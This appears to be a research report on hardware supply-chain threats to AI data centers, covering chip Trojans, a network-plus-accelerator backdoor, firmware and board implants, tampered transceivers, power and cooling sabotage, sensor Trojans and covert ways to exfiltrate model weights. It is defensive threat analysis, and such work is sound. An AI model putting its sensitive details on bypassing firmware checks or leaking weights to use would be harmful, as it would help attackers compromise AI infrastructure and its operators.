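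Each time a chosen wire in the processor switches, a little charge moves onto the capacitor, and it leaks away between switches. Normal programs rarely switch that wire, so the charge stays near zero. The attacker's program switches it over and over. After an average of 7 to 14 switches, depending on the version and the speed, the charge crosses a threshold, and the payload changes the single bit that records whether the running program has administrator privileges.

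The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never set off the trigger. The trigger needs as little as one extra gate, while a digital version they built for comparison needed 91. It draws at most half a microwatt, while the processor uses more than 6 milliwatts even on standby. It would be hard to find by measuring power because the normal fluctuations are much larger than what it draws.

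Yang and colleagues had laid out the chip themselves, so they knew which wire and which bit to use. An insider at a foundry would have to work that out from the layout, which the researchers expect to be harder but possible.

The attacker also has to run a program on the altered machine. Any customer can do that on a cluster that rents out computing time. On a company's private training cluster, the attacker first needs some limited access, which the Trojan then turns into full control.

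#### Accelerators that carry half of an attack

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack on AI hardware, split between a neural network and the accelerator that runs it. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number. The attacker adjusts up to three neurons so that they produce unusually large numbers whenever a picture contains a particular square of three by three pixels. On a normal chip, the network still gives the right answer.

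The altered accelerator contains a circuit that compares a few bits of those numbers with a threshold. If the bits exceed the threshold, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer. On standard sets of test images, the network by itself gave that answer at most 0.6 percent of the time, but the version with one adjusted neuron gave it every time on the altered accelerator. Security tools that examine only the network find very little, because it misbehaves only on the altered hardware.

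Amgain and colleagues argue, without having run any hardware tests, that the hardware part is undetectable. They skipped the tests because the extra circuits can take up as little as 0.01 percent of the accelerator's area and power, which they say is less than the normal variation between chips. They worked with small image classifiers and custom accelerators for devices such as vehicles and sensors, and explicitly excluded commercial GPUs.

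The attacker has to alter both the chip and the weights, and ensure that the adjusted neurons run on the altered circuits. That is plausible when a small firm hands its model to a hardware vendor for installation. A frontier AI company trains its own models, replaces them every few months, and has no reason to give the weights to a chip maker. If it bought an altered accelerator, the altered circuits would have no effect because its models would not contain the adjusted neurons.

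Amgain and colleagues cite a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA as evidence that chip backdoors exist outside laboratories. Two researchers reported it in 2012, and the manufacturer described it as a factory test function. It is closer to a forgotten maintenance login than to a Trojan that someone secretly added to the design.

#### How far this is from a GPU

The processor that King and colleagues altered had perhaps ten million transistors, and the one that Yang and colleagues built had fewer. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, has about 80 billion, and its later Blackwell chips have 208 billion. Yang and colleagues made their chip with 65-nanometer technology, which was then about a decade old. TSMC makes the H100 on one of the world's most advanced production lines, and few people outside TSMC and Nvidia know the process well.

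A chip's size may not protect it, though. Yang and colleagues expected a Trojan to be easier to fit and harder to find in the processors of ordinary PCs and servers, because a complex chip has more suitable wires. The one difficulty they foresaw was that these processors contain several copies of the same circuit, so the attacker can't be sure which copy will run the trigger program. This difficulty would be much greater with a GPU, which has thousands of copies.

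The payload would also have to be different, because nobody logs in to a GPU and so there is no password check to bypass. An attacker might weaken the separation between two customers' memory or make the chip's own encryption keys predictable. No public experiment seems to have done either by altering the circuits of a commercial GPU.

The experiments show that a tiny change to a chip can have very large effects, and that one such change works in real silicon. It doesn't follow that anyone could do the same to a current GPU on a production schedule. A state with people inside the designer, the foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks might manage it, though its own companies would probably buy the altered chips too.

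### On the circuit board

Adding a part to a finished board is much easier than changing a chip. The natural targets are the BMC and the small memory chip that holds its firmware. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can change the server's startup settings, install firmware, control how the machine boots and switch the power off and on. An attacker who controls the BMC can therefore take over the rest of the server without knowing anything about AI.

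The connection between the BMC and its firmware memory is also easy to interfere with, because it has only a handful of wires and runs at a modest speed. The links that feed an accelerator have many more wires and run so fast that even a slight disturbance causes errors. An implant on the BMC connection can be small and simple, since it only has to change some of the firmware on its way to the BMC. The copy in the memory chip stays intact, so anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong.

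In October 2018, Bloomberg alleged that Supermicro boards contained this kind of implant, and a few researchers then checked whether it could work. Trammell Hudson showed a proof of concept at a hacker conference in Germany that December. He interfered with the firmware on a Supermicro board while the BMC was reading it, and got his own commands to run. His equipment was much larger than a grain of rice, but he argued that the circuit was simple enough to fit into something that small.

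In 2019 Monta Elkins, a security researcher, soldered a chip a few millimeters wide onto a Cisco firewall. When the firewall started up, the chip sent it commands as if from an administrator's directly attached terminal, changing the settings to give Elkins remote access. *Wired* reported that the chip cost about $2 and the tools about $200. Elkins wanted to show that a hobbyist could do it, and he used a chip that anyone can order.

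Newer machines check a digital signature on their firmware before running it, which should stop an implant that changes the firmware as the machine reads it. But in 2019, Hudson and another researcher, Peter Bosch, found that some computers with Intel's version of this check read part of the firmware again after approving it. A device on the connection could supply the genuine firmware for the check and altered firmware afterwards. Intel issued a fix, but buyers can't easily tell whether a particular board has the same weakness.

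These demonstrations show that such tampering is physically possible. They don't make Bloomberg's account any more likely to be true, because each researcher altered a single device on his own bench and never had to get it past a factory's tests or deliver it to a chosen buyer.

People who could add a malicious part to a server's circuit board include staff at the contract manufacturer, repair shops and anyone who can open the crate in transit. The part would be physical evidence that an inspection could find, but a buyer would be unlikely to notice it by chance, because an AI server's board carries thousands of parts, many of them tiny and unlabeled. The attacker would also have to alter each server individually, whereas they could copy a malicious firmware file to ten thousand servers.

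### In the firmware

Reinstalling an operating system rewrites the disk, but firmware is stored in separate memory chips on the board, which the installer normally never touches. When the server starts, the firmware initializes the hardware and then loads the operating system, so malicious firmware can tamper with each fresh installation as it starts. According to Guo and Tomlinson, such code can survive wiping the system, replacing the disk and a factory reset. They list GPUs, network cards and storage controllers among the parts that have their own firmware, so cleaning the main board may not be enough.

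Installing a clean copy of the firmware may not undo tampering, because the old firmware often carries out the update. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware that it had found in the management controllers of HPE servers, which HPE calls iLO. The malware blocked updates while displaying a message that they had succeeded, and it repeatedly erased the servers' disks. It probably arrived over a network after the servers were in use, but it would have blocked updates in the same way on a server that was already infected when delivered.

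An attacker can alter a server's firmware without changing its hardware. Programmers at the firmware supplier could do this, as could the contract manufacturer, the integrator that updates the machine before delivery, a dealer in used parts or a previous customer. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC) and gave it back. When the researchers rented the same machine again, IBM had removed a user account they had added, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM then changed its procedures to reinstall BMC firmware between customers.

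In one case, malicious startup firmware may have arrived with the hardware. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported in 2017 on a victim who appeared to have bought a used motherboard from an online dealer. In 2022, Kaspersky described later versions of the same malware, which it called CosmicStrand. It found them on private individuals' computers and could not confirm the dealer story or establish how the firmware got there.

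#### Two accidental flaws

Firmware flaws give a better idea of what an attacker gains. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in management software from AMI. AMI supplies firmware to many server makers, so the flaw affected several brands. An attacker who could send the BMC a network request could skip the login by forging part of it. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10.

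Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on several products, including an HPE machine that holds eight Nvidia GPUs. According to Eclypsium, an intruder could control the server remotely, install malware, replace firmware, permanently disable the board, or restart the machine endlessly without the owner being able to stop it. In June 2025, it became the first BMC flaw that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

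The other case involves the check that is supposed to keep malicious firmware off Supermicro BMCs. Nvidia's security researchers found a way around it, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. In September, the security company Binarly reported a way around the fix and another flaw of the same kind. The BMC relied on a list inside the uploaded file to determine which parts of the file to check. An attacker could rewrite the list so that the BMC checked genuine code but installed something else.

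Binarly said that one of its methods also defeated the root of trust, the protected component meant to catch this sort of change. The attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC. Supermicro released new fixes and said it knew of no attacks using the flaws.

As far as anyone has shown, all of these flaws were mistakes. They were in different companies' products, so an attacker could not simply use one after the other on the same server. Between them, though, they removed the two main obstacles to altering a BMC, the login and the signature check. Someone who handles servers before delivery and knows of similar flaws could install malicious firmware through a network cable, without opening the case or getting help from the manufacturer.

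Altered firmware is hard to notice because the server looks the same and can run at full speed. Checking the version reported by the BMC doesn't help much, since malicious firmware can report a false one. An attacker with a limited budget would therefore probably choose firmware over the other methods. The drawbacks for the attacker are that the owner can replace the firmware, at least by reading and rewriting the memory chip directly, and that malicious code written for one version may not work on the next.

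### What an altered part could reach

Companies usually store model weights in encrypted form, but a server can't calculate with encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere between the disk and the accelerator's arithmetic circuits. The table shows their path through a typical server. "Protected mode" means features, which vendors call confidential computing, that keep data encrypted for more of that path.

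| Where the weights are | State | Altered part that could expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Normally encrypted | A chip or firmware that makes or handles the keys |
| Server's main memory | Readable, unless the processor runs in protected mode | Processor, startup firmware or BMC |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Readable, unless both ends run in protected mode | Either end of the link; a board implant only with great difficulty |
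| Accelerator's memory | Readable on Nvidia's H100, even in protected mode | Accelerator or its firmware |
| Arithmetic circuits | Always readable | Accelerator |

The accelerator's memory is the most valuable target. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a model's weights often have to pass from this memory into the accelerator for each piece of text the model produces, so they stay in the memory in readable form for as long as the model is in use. Nvidia could leave the memory unencrypted because it is in the same package as the accelerator, which makes it very hard to tap from outside. A Trojan inside the accelerator would already be past that barrier.

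But one accelerator holds only a small part of a large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and an altered one would hold at most 8 percent of the weights at a time. An attacker who tampered with a whole product line would have access to every part of the model, but one who got only a single altered accelerator into the building would need to be lucky or wait while the operator moved different parts of the model through it.

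A BMC isn't connected to the accelerator's memory as directly, but it can reach the weights in other ways. In 2018 three researchers showed that an attacker who controlled the management controller of an HPE server could read and write the server's main memory. The weights may pass through main memory while the model loads. Guo and Tomlinson note that a BMC can also make the server load an operating system that the attacker has modified. That system can read the weights from the accelerator, or get the keys from the storage system, as legitimate software would. Protected mode is meant to prevent this by requiring the server to prove what it is running before it receives the keys.

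The startup firmware has powers similar to the BMC's but lacks its separate network connection. A Trojan in the main processor could read whatever that processor handles. An implant on the board can do little by itself, so its reach depends on the BMC or other component it subverts.

#### Sabotage

Sabotage takes less access than theft. Smith and Ingram point out that an attacker may only want to slow an AI system down or make its answers unreliable. A compromised BMC can slow the system by cutting the power at bad moments, and an altered accelerator could make its answers unreliable by getting a few calculations wrong. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers substantially reduced the accuracy of models by changing bits in a GPU's memory, without altering the hardware.

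Tampering can easily pass for ordinary failure, because hardware in large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. They write that a single failed machine can set off a chain of problems that halts a training run of several weeks. Many defective chips, they add, pass today's factory tests and then make occasional errors without warning, a problem engineers call silent data corruption.

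Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while the company trained its largest model on about 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. One more crash a day would hardly have stood out. A saboteur who wanted to do serious damage would have to cause many more, and engineers would start replacing the machines that failed most often.

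#### How stolen data could leave

The malicious processor that King and colleagues designed in 2008 sent out stolen passwords by overwriting packets that the computer was already transmitting. The computer therefore sent no more packets than before, and its operating system had no record of the new contents. But each altered packet had to carry the attacker's address as its destination, so a firewall that allows traffic only to a short list of known addresses would have blocked it.

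A BMC has its own network port, commonly fast enough to move a terabyte within hours. The port connects to a management network that links the BMC to the administrators' computers and every other BMC in the cluster, but normally not to the internet. The attacker could search that network for a machine with internet access, and would find one quickly if the site were badly configured. At a well-run site, a BMC that sends out a steady stream of data should stand out, since it normally transmits little more than temperatures, fan speeds and other status reports.

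The model's own answers are harder to block, because a company that sells access to a model has to send them out. An altered accelerator could in principle influence the choice of words so that each token carried one hidden bit, and the attacker would need only an ordinary customer account to collect the bits. No one has publicly built this into an accelerator, so these figures are only illustrative. At 100 tokens per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds to leak, while a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years. Ten thousand simultaneous conversations would cut that to about three months, but only if all the accelerators serving them were altered and sent different parts of the model.

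## What could a tampered cable or optical transceiver do?

The most plausible use of a tampered cable or transceiver is to disrupt the network. Using one to steal model weights would be extremely difficult, because the fastest links carry far more data than these parts could store or send elsewhere.

US officials worry about both, and about malware. In August 2026, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models because of these concerns.

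### Which cables contain a processor?

Most links within a rack are copper, and most links between racks are optical fiber. Quinn explains in the newsletter ChinaTalk (October 2026) that signals in a copper wire blur into each other at high speeds, so copper only works over short distances. Fiber reaches much further, but an optical module uses about a hundred times as much power as a one-meter passive copper cable.

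| Part | Typical use | Electronics inside | Processor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper cable | Links within a rack | At most a memory chip that identifies the cable | No |
| Passive fiber | Links between racks | None | No |
| Active copper cable | Slightly longer copper links | Chips that amplify or clean up the signal | Often |
| Active optical cable | Links between racks | A transceiver permanently attached at each end | Yes |
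| Management network cable | Connecting BMCs | None | No |
| USB cable | Maintenance | Sometimes a small identification chip | Not normally |
| Optical transceiver | Each end of a fiber link | Laser, signal processor, microcontroller | Yes |

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the firmware of a part that already has a processor. A part without one needs an implant, which can fit inside a cable's plug. The security company Hak5 sells the O.MG Cable to security testers. It looks and works like an ordinary USB cable, but one plug contains a tiny computer with a Wi-Fi radio. A tester nearby can make it type commands into a machine as if it were a keyboard. The most expensive version costs less than $200 and can also record keystrokes from a keyboard connected through it. The NSA's catalogue had offered something similar years earlier.

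In a data center, a tampered USB cable would be most useful on an administrator's desk, or on the cart with a keyboard and screen that technicians wheel up to a faulty server. It couldn't be used to attack the fast links between accelerators, which don't use USB.

An implant in a cable can leak data without a processor or power supply. *Reflecthernet* (Granier, Davy and colleagues, 2026) describes an implant made of a few simple electronic parts placed inside an ordinary network cable. The implant transmits nothing by itself, but when the researchers aimed a radio signal at the cable, the reflection changed with the data passing through it. They recovered nearly all of the data from 3 meters away in an office, and measurements in a shielded chamber showed that a stronger signal would extend the range.

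This attack worked in one direction on a link running at 100 megabits per second. An 800-gigabit link splits its data into several lanes, and the signal in each lane typically changes more than 400 times as fast. Management cables are a more realistic target because they commonly run at one gigabit per second, and Granier and colleagues suggest that extra parts could force such a link down to 100 megabits. An unexpectedly slow management link is therefore worth checking. The attacker would also need radio equipment within a few meters of the cable, inside a guarded building, and would learn little from encrypted traffic.

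### How a transceiver works

One end of an optical transceiver plugs into a switch or a server's network card, and the other end connects to the fiber. Outgoing data arrives as an electrical signal that has lost some quality crossing the circuit board. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it up, and the transceiver then uses it to vary the light from a laser. Incoming light hits a detector, which turns it into a faint current. An amplifier strengthens the current so that the DSP can read it.

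A separate microcontroller sets the laser, controls the DSP and communicates with the switch. Traffic goes through the DSP, not the microcontroller. This affects what each supplier could do, because the company that assembles the module often buys the DSP from another company. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm that covers the optics industry, gives the example of a module from a Chinese company's overseas brand with a DSP from Marvell and optics from Lumentum, both American companies. An assembler that tampered only with the microcontroller's firmware could control the laser but couldn't read the traffic.

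The module also has a small memory. *EEPROM in Fiber Optics*, a guide from the vendor Vitex, explains that the switch's operating system reads the module's identity, calibration, warning thresholds and firmware state from this memory each time someone plugs the module in.

### Could it steal data?

Quinn argues that fears of espionage through transceivers are unfounded, because large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the module and the module has no outside connection of its own. It could scramble the bits passing through it, but it couldn't read them, store them or send them elsewhere. Cignal AI argues much the same, adds that the data moves too fast for the module to analyze, and concludes that there is no real security risk.

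In a July 2026 fact sheet, which Quinn quotes, the FCC named transceivers and warned that compromised components could "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute U.S. communications", but it gave no example. Independent specialists also disagree with one another, as Schuman (2026) reports in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, takes data theft seriously because modern transceivers often have firmware, memory and management interfaces. Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant, calls the module "comparatively dumb" and considers the near-term espionage risk from current Chinese products thin. He thinks security chiefs should instead spend their money on reducing the risks from software suppliers and stolen logins.

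Quinn and Cignal AI describe an ordinary module, and a malicious one could contain more. *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (benjojo, 2022) describes a module that a Russian company openly sold for about $150. It contained a programmable chip and a small Linux computer with 512 megabytes of memory and about 4 gigabytes of storage. The owner could set it to copy selected packets to the internal computer. With a more expensive software package, it could also forward selected traffic to another address over the same link, so it didn't need a separate outside connection.

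But that module was built for one-gigabit-per-second links, and its internal computer could handle only about an eighth of that speed. It was also noticeably longer than a normal module, and its case reached 55 to 60 °C.

In *FlexSFP*, Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype transceiver that rewrote the source address of outgoing packets at 10 gigabits per second. It drew about 1.5 watts, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary module. They ruled out inspecting packet contents in detail, which needs more memory and computing power, and they expect size, power and heat to be obstacles at 100 gigabits per second and above.

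New AI clusters commonly use 800-gigabit modules, which are 80 times faster than the prototype. If the extra power grew in proportion to speed, the added electronics would draw about 50 watts, roughly three times what a whole 800-gigabit module normally uses. A buyer would therefore probably notice the heat if somebody added full traffic inspection to an existing module. A state with its own chip designers might still be able to add it unnoticed, because a purpose-built chip would need much less power.

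#### Are the links inside a training cluster encrypted?

The sceptical case depends on traffic being encrypted, and the evidence for that is weakest inside a training cluster. Quinn cites Microsoft's statement that it encrypts all Azure traffic by default, both within and between regions. But that statement comes from a passage in Microsoft's documentation about traffic moving between data centers, outside the physical boundaries that Microsoft controls, so it doesn't establish that Microsoft encrypts the links between accelerators in one building. Cignal AI says only that large cloud companies specify MACsec, a standard for encrypting each link between neighboring devices, "in many cases".

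AI companies publish little about which of their internal links they encrypt. In 2025 the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, released a networking standard for AI clusters with optional encryption. Operators have some reason to leave it off, since it can add cost and delay to links that a training run uses constantly, and the cables never leave a guarded building. Granier and colleagues write that people sometimes consider internal wired networks safe and keep running software on them that doesn't encrypt its traffic, though the researchers know of no large study of how common this is.

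In many training setups, accelerators fetch parts of the model from each other over the network at every step. A cautious operator should therefore assume that a transceiver might carry readable weights unless they have turned on encryption and checked that it covers the links between accelerators.

Even then, stealing the weights would be very hard. At 800 gigabits per second, a terabyte passes through a module in ten seconds, but 4 gigabytes of storage would fill up in 0.04 seconds. The module would then have to send the data out through a network that normally has no direct route to the internet. An attacker might have more success stealing a password or encryption key that a program sent unencrypted, if the module could pick out the right packet. Links that leave the building would offer an easier way out, but operators are much more likely to encrypt those.

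### Could it pass malware to the switch?

An attacker could try to trigger a bug in the switch's software by putting malformed data in the module memory that the switch reads. Quinn accepts that this is possible but says that the bug would have to exist already and that nobody has documented such an attack with a transceiver. The bug would also have to be in the particular software that the target uses. The data is short and follows a published format, so it is easier to check than most of what a switch receives.

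A successful attack on the switch would be much worse than a malicious module alone, because a switch handles traffic from many links and, if it encrypts them, also holds the keys. The attack is therefore worth guarding against even though it is unlikely, especially since operators can lower the odds further by keeping the switch's software up to date.

A module with enough computing power could also insert its own packets into the traffic to attack servers directly. The Russian module has a feature that answers requests meant for another machine, although benjojo struggled to make it work. MACsec would stop this attack as well, because the device at the other end rejects packets from anyone who doesn't have the key.

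### Could it disrupt a training run?

Disruption is much easier because the microcontroller already controls the laser. Malicious firmware could switch the laser off, and encryption would not prevent this. The sceptics and the supporters of a ban largely agree that disruption is plausible. Quinn considers it the only plausible harm of the three, and Swarztrauber, in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America’s AI Data Centers*, argues for a ban partly because compromised firmware could degrade or disable links.

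According to Quinn, the FCC fears that somebody could subtly alter the controller's circuits so that they misbehave after a rare event, such as a sudden rise in temperature. Quinn cites some of the experiments with malicious chips as evidence that this is feasible in silicon generally. But a manufacturer that writes the module's firmware would not need to alter the circuits.

Making many modules fail at the same moment would be harder. A module normally has no way to receive a signal from its manufacturer, and technicians install modules over many months, so simple timers would go off at different times. A malicious firmware update would be more effective if the operator installed it everywhere at once. Operators can limit that risk by updating a few modules first and waiting before updating the rest.

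#### What many failures would do

The accelerators in a training run must exchange results at every step, so one broken link can stall the whole job. The software then usually restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Meta attributed 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to network switches and cables, about one every day and a half.

A large cluster has spare paths between its switches, but an accelerator often has only one link to the nearest switch. Suppose each server has eight accelerators, each with its own fiber link and a module at each end of the link. If 1 percent of the modules failed at random, about 15 percent of the servers would lose at least one link. If 5 percent failed, about 56 percent would.

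In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, those links would use 200,000 modules. If 1 percent of them failed and each took five minutes to replace, twenty technicians with 2,000 spares could finish in a little over eight hours. If half of them failed, the same technicians would need about seventeen days of round-the-clock work, and probably nobody would have 100,000 spares. Cignal AI reports that supply is already short and expects that replacing the largest Chinese manufacturers' output would take years. The model would still be saved in its last checkpoint, so the company would mainly lose time.

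Some newer switches put the optical parts on the same board or in the same package as the switching chip. Quinn notes that this makes servicing much more expensive. It would also make a suspect part harder to replace.

A tampered transceiver module is poorly suited to secretly corrupting an AI model. Network equipment attaches a checksum to each packet, so the receiver would discard almost all packets with randomly altered bits. To get false numbers through, the module would have to change the packet and recalculate the checksum at the link's full speed, and it couldn't do this on a link protected by MACsec.

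#### How an operator would notice

A single dead link would look like an ordinary fault, but hundreds failing within minutes would be suspicious, particularly if their modules had the same manufacturer or firmware version. Operators who record the manufacturer and firmware version of the module in every port could spot a shared manufacturer or version quickly.

Sabotage that only slowed the network would be harder to recognize. A module could cause occasional errors, forcing the network to resend data while the other accelerators waited. Switches count errors on each port, which would show where the trouble was but not whether it was deliberate.

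Modules also report their temperature, voltage, laser current, and the strength of the light they send and receive, according to the equipment seller Network Devices Inc. But Tsukerman warned in Schuman's article that an attacker could manipulate diagnostic information. Comparing the readings from both ends of the fiber is safer. If one module reports a normal laser while the other reports receiving very little light, the fiber may be dirty or damaged, or one of the readings may be false. To narrow down the cause, technicians can clean the fiber and then replace each module in turn with one from a different manufacturer.

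## What could tampered power and cooling equipment do?

Tampered power or cooling equipment could shut down an AI data center and, in the worst case, keep it closed for months. Tampering with this equipment would be a poor way to steal model weights, because none of it handles them.

No public case shows anyone altering power or cooling equipment before delivery to attack a data center, and the best-known operations against power grids came through networks. According to Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026), the Russian malware Industroyer cut power to Kyiv in 2016 by using the grid's own communication protocols to open circuit breakers. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Miller (2025) described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group active since at least 2021, which avoids notice by using administration tools already on its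 victims' computers. Attackers who can get in through a network have little need to alter a transformer, so tampering before delivery makes more sense against a site whose control network they can't reach.

### How the equipment is controlled

Electricity usually reaches a rack through one or more transformers, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and a power distribution unit (PDU). The servers turn almost all of it into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, metal plates on the chips pass the heat to a coolant, and a coolant distribution unit (CDU) transfers it to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the building.

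A transformer's core and windings contain no electronics, so nobody can send them a command. But a large transformer also has fans, temperature sensors and protective relays, which make a circuit breaker disconnect the transformer when they detect a fault. Some large transformers also have equipment that adjusts their voltage while they run. These attachments have controllers, often made by a different company from the one that made the transformer.

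A UPS needs software for its basic job. Its processor controls when the batteries take over, and its inverter converts their direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Elsewhere in the building, pumps, valves and breakers often depend on small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs). In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) call PLCs an under-appreciated attack route, but add that their supply chains are more diversified.

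| Equipment | Processor? | Typical remote connection | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Only in its attachments | Sometimes, for monitoring | Disconnect the supply, stop the fans or set the wrong voltage |
| UPS | Yes | Network card; often a link to the vendor | Cut the power, or fail to take over from the grid |
| Battery | Yes, in its management system | Usually through the UPS; sometimes its own | Disconnect the battery or weaken its protection against overheating |
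| PDU | In monitored and switched models | Network port | Switch off racks; reveal how much power each one uses |
| CDU | Yes | Building network; sometimes a link to the vendor | Slow the pumps, close valves or report false temperatures |
| Building controllers | Yes | Building network; contractors may log in remotely | Affect many machines at once |

Vendors often want remote access to diagnose faults and install updates. A dishonest vendor, or someone who broke into the vendor's systems, could misuse that access in the same way as a backdoor, even though the owner agreed to it, and wouldn't have to alter the hardware.

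Shared control settings can make many data centers disconnect from the grid at once. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in Virginia made the voltage dip several times, data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup supplies almost simultaneously. Many UPSs counted the dips and were set to stay off the grid after a certain number. The backup supplies worked in this accident, but a tampered UPS could disconnect from the grid and then fail to power the servers.

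### How much time would operators have?

If the cooling fails, the coolant warms at a rate that depends on the heat going in, the mass of the liquid, and its specific heat (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree). Suppose a rack gives off 120 kilowatts into 100 kilograms of water-based coolant that no longer loses any heat. The specific heat of such a coolant is about 4 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so:

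120 kW ÷ (100 kg × 4 kJ/kg·°C) = 0.3 °C per second

The coolant would warm by 30 °C in 100 seconds.

In a real loop, pipes and metal plates absorb some of the heat, and a loop that serves several racks may hold more or less liquid for each one. The calculation also assumes that the pumps keep mixing the coolant. If they stop, only the liquid next to the chips absorbs much heat at first. With 5 kilograms of liquid there instead of 100, the temperature would rise by 6 °C per second, ignoring the heat absorbed by the metal.

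Chips also slow down as they approach their temperature limit and shut off if they get too hot. If this slowdown cut the heat in the example to 40 kilowatts, the coolant would take five minutes to warm by 30 °C. A technician would still have little time to find the right machine and work out what is wrong, so the outcome depends mostly on automatic protection. Usually, the rack would switch itself off, and the training run would restart from its last checkpoint once the cooling worked again.

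#### From an outage to lasting damage

To cause lasting damage, an attacker has to get past this protection or harm something it doesn't cover. For example, cooling that runs too cold can make water condense on electronics, and excessive voltage can destroy power supplies. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009. It changed their speed through their controllers while operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet infected controllers already in use, but a supplier could deliver a controller with similar code inside. Data centers can limit this danger with safety cut-offs that work independently of the main controller.

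Batteries are a particular concern because they can burn. In September 2025, an accidental fire broke out at a South Korean government data center while workers were moving its UPS's lithium batteries, and it took more than 600 government systems offline. Tampering with a battery management system might also cause a fire, because these systems help prevent overcharging and overheating.

Replacing the damaged part may take much longer than repairing the computers. Harris and Harris write that many critical data center components are on back order for several years. Destroying a large transformer could therefore close a data center for longer than overheating a rack would, unless the site has a spare or its other transformers can carry the load.

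### Tampered sensors

Automatic protection depends on accurate sensor readings. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the analog part of ordinary sensors, which handles the electrical signal before it becomes digital data. A physical signal, such as laser light, ultrasound or radio waves, would then make the sensor give false readings or stop working. The attacker needed no access to the software of the system using the sensor.

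They tried this on 14 sensors of six kinds, including temperature and pressure sensors. The triggers worked in 82 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the sensor, and none of the altered sensors was triggered by accident during the tests. Until triggered, their readings differed from those of unaltered sensors by about 2 percent or less on average. Some alterations added about a dozen small parts, while others added one or none.

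In one experiment, the trigger made a temperature sensor report a constant low value. Wang and colleagues were considering heating systems, where this would keep the heater on. In a cooling system, a low reading could make the controller slow the pumps. Another sensor, altered without adding parts, read as much as 11.6 °C too low or 27.1 °C too high under a radio signal. The unaltered version read at most 2.2 °C too low or 5.6 °C too high. A controller trying to keep coolant at 40 °C would let it reach nearly 52 °C if its sensor read 11.6 °C too low.

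This kind of tampering could get past a check of the controller's firmware, because the firmware would be genuine. Wang and colleagues also expect the smallest changes to look like manufacturing defects or cheap parts.

But the researchers did not test data center equipment, and they built most of the added circuits as prototypes on separate boards. The attacker also had to be close. The light sensors responded to a laser from 1 meter away, and the longest range they report is 5.1 meters, for ultrasound aimed at a microphone. In a data center, somebody would have to bring a transmitter into the building or hide one there in advance, and metal cabinets could block the signal.

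Shielding the sensors and comparing readings from several of them would help. If the coolant sensor reads 40 °C while the chips are getting hotter at the same workload, something is wrong. The chips also have temperature sensors inside the silicon, so a false coolant reading by itself would probably slow the servers or shut them down before it destroyed them.

### What power readings can reveal

A power distribution unit (PDU) already measures electricity use, so one that secretly sent its readings to an outsider would be a simple spying device. In large training runs, thousands of accelerators start, wait and stop together, which can change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly, according to Meta's Llama 3 paper. An outsider with the readings could tell when a run started, roughly how large it was and how often it failed. This information could interest a rival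 or a foreign government.

Detailed readings can reveal more. Harris and Harris say they watched a live demonstration in which an attacker reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model (the arrangement of its layers, not its weights) from the power consumption of the hardware running it. They don't name the attack or give details of the equipment or accuracy. Doing the same to a frontier model would be much harder with an ordinary PDU, because its meters typically combine the power use of several accelerators and report it far too slowly to follow individual calculations.

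Stealing the weights this way looks close to impossible. If the meters at a site sent out 1,000 readings per second, each of 16 bits, they would take almost 16 years to send a terabyte, and very little of that data would reveal anything about the weights. Harris and Harris still consider it plausible that some states can extract weights directly through leaked signals such as radio emissions, sound or vibration, but they redacted the passage that might explain why.

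Power equipment could also receive data that malware sends on purpose. In 2018, researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that malware on a computer with no network connection could send data by varying the computer's power use. They received about 10 bits per second at a building's electrical panel and up to 1,000 on the power line closer to the computer. Even at the slower rate, malware could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under half a minute. A tampered PDU would be well placed to pick up the signal, but the attacker would first need malware on the server and a way to get the PDU's recordings out.

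### Radios in inverters, batteries and cranes

A hidden radio could solve that last problem and also let an attacker send commands to a UPS or battery without going through the site's firewall. US officials have worried about this since reports of undocumented radios in Chinese equipment.

Reuters published the main report on May 14, 2025. In TechCentral's version, two unnamed people said that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. One of them said that similar devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Neither would name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that undocumented functions may not be malicious. China's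 embassy in Washington accused critics of distorting and smearing the country's infrastructure achievements.

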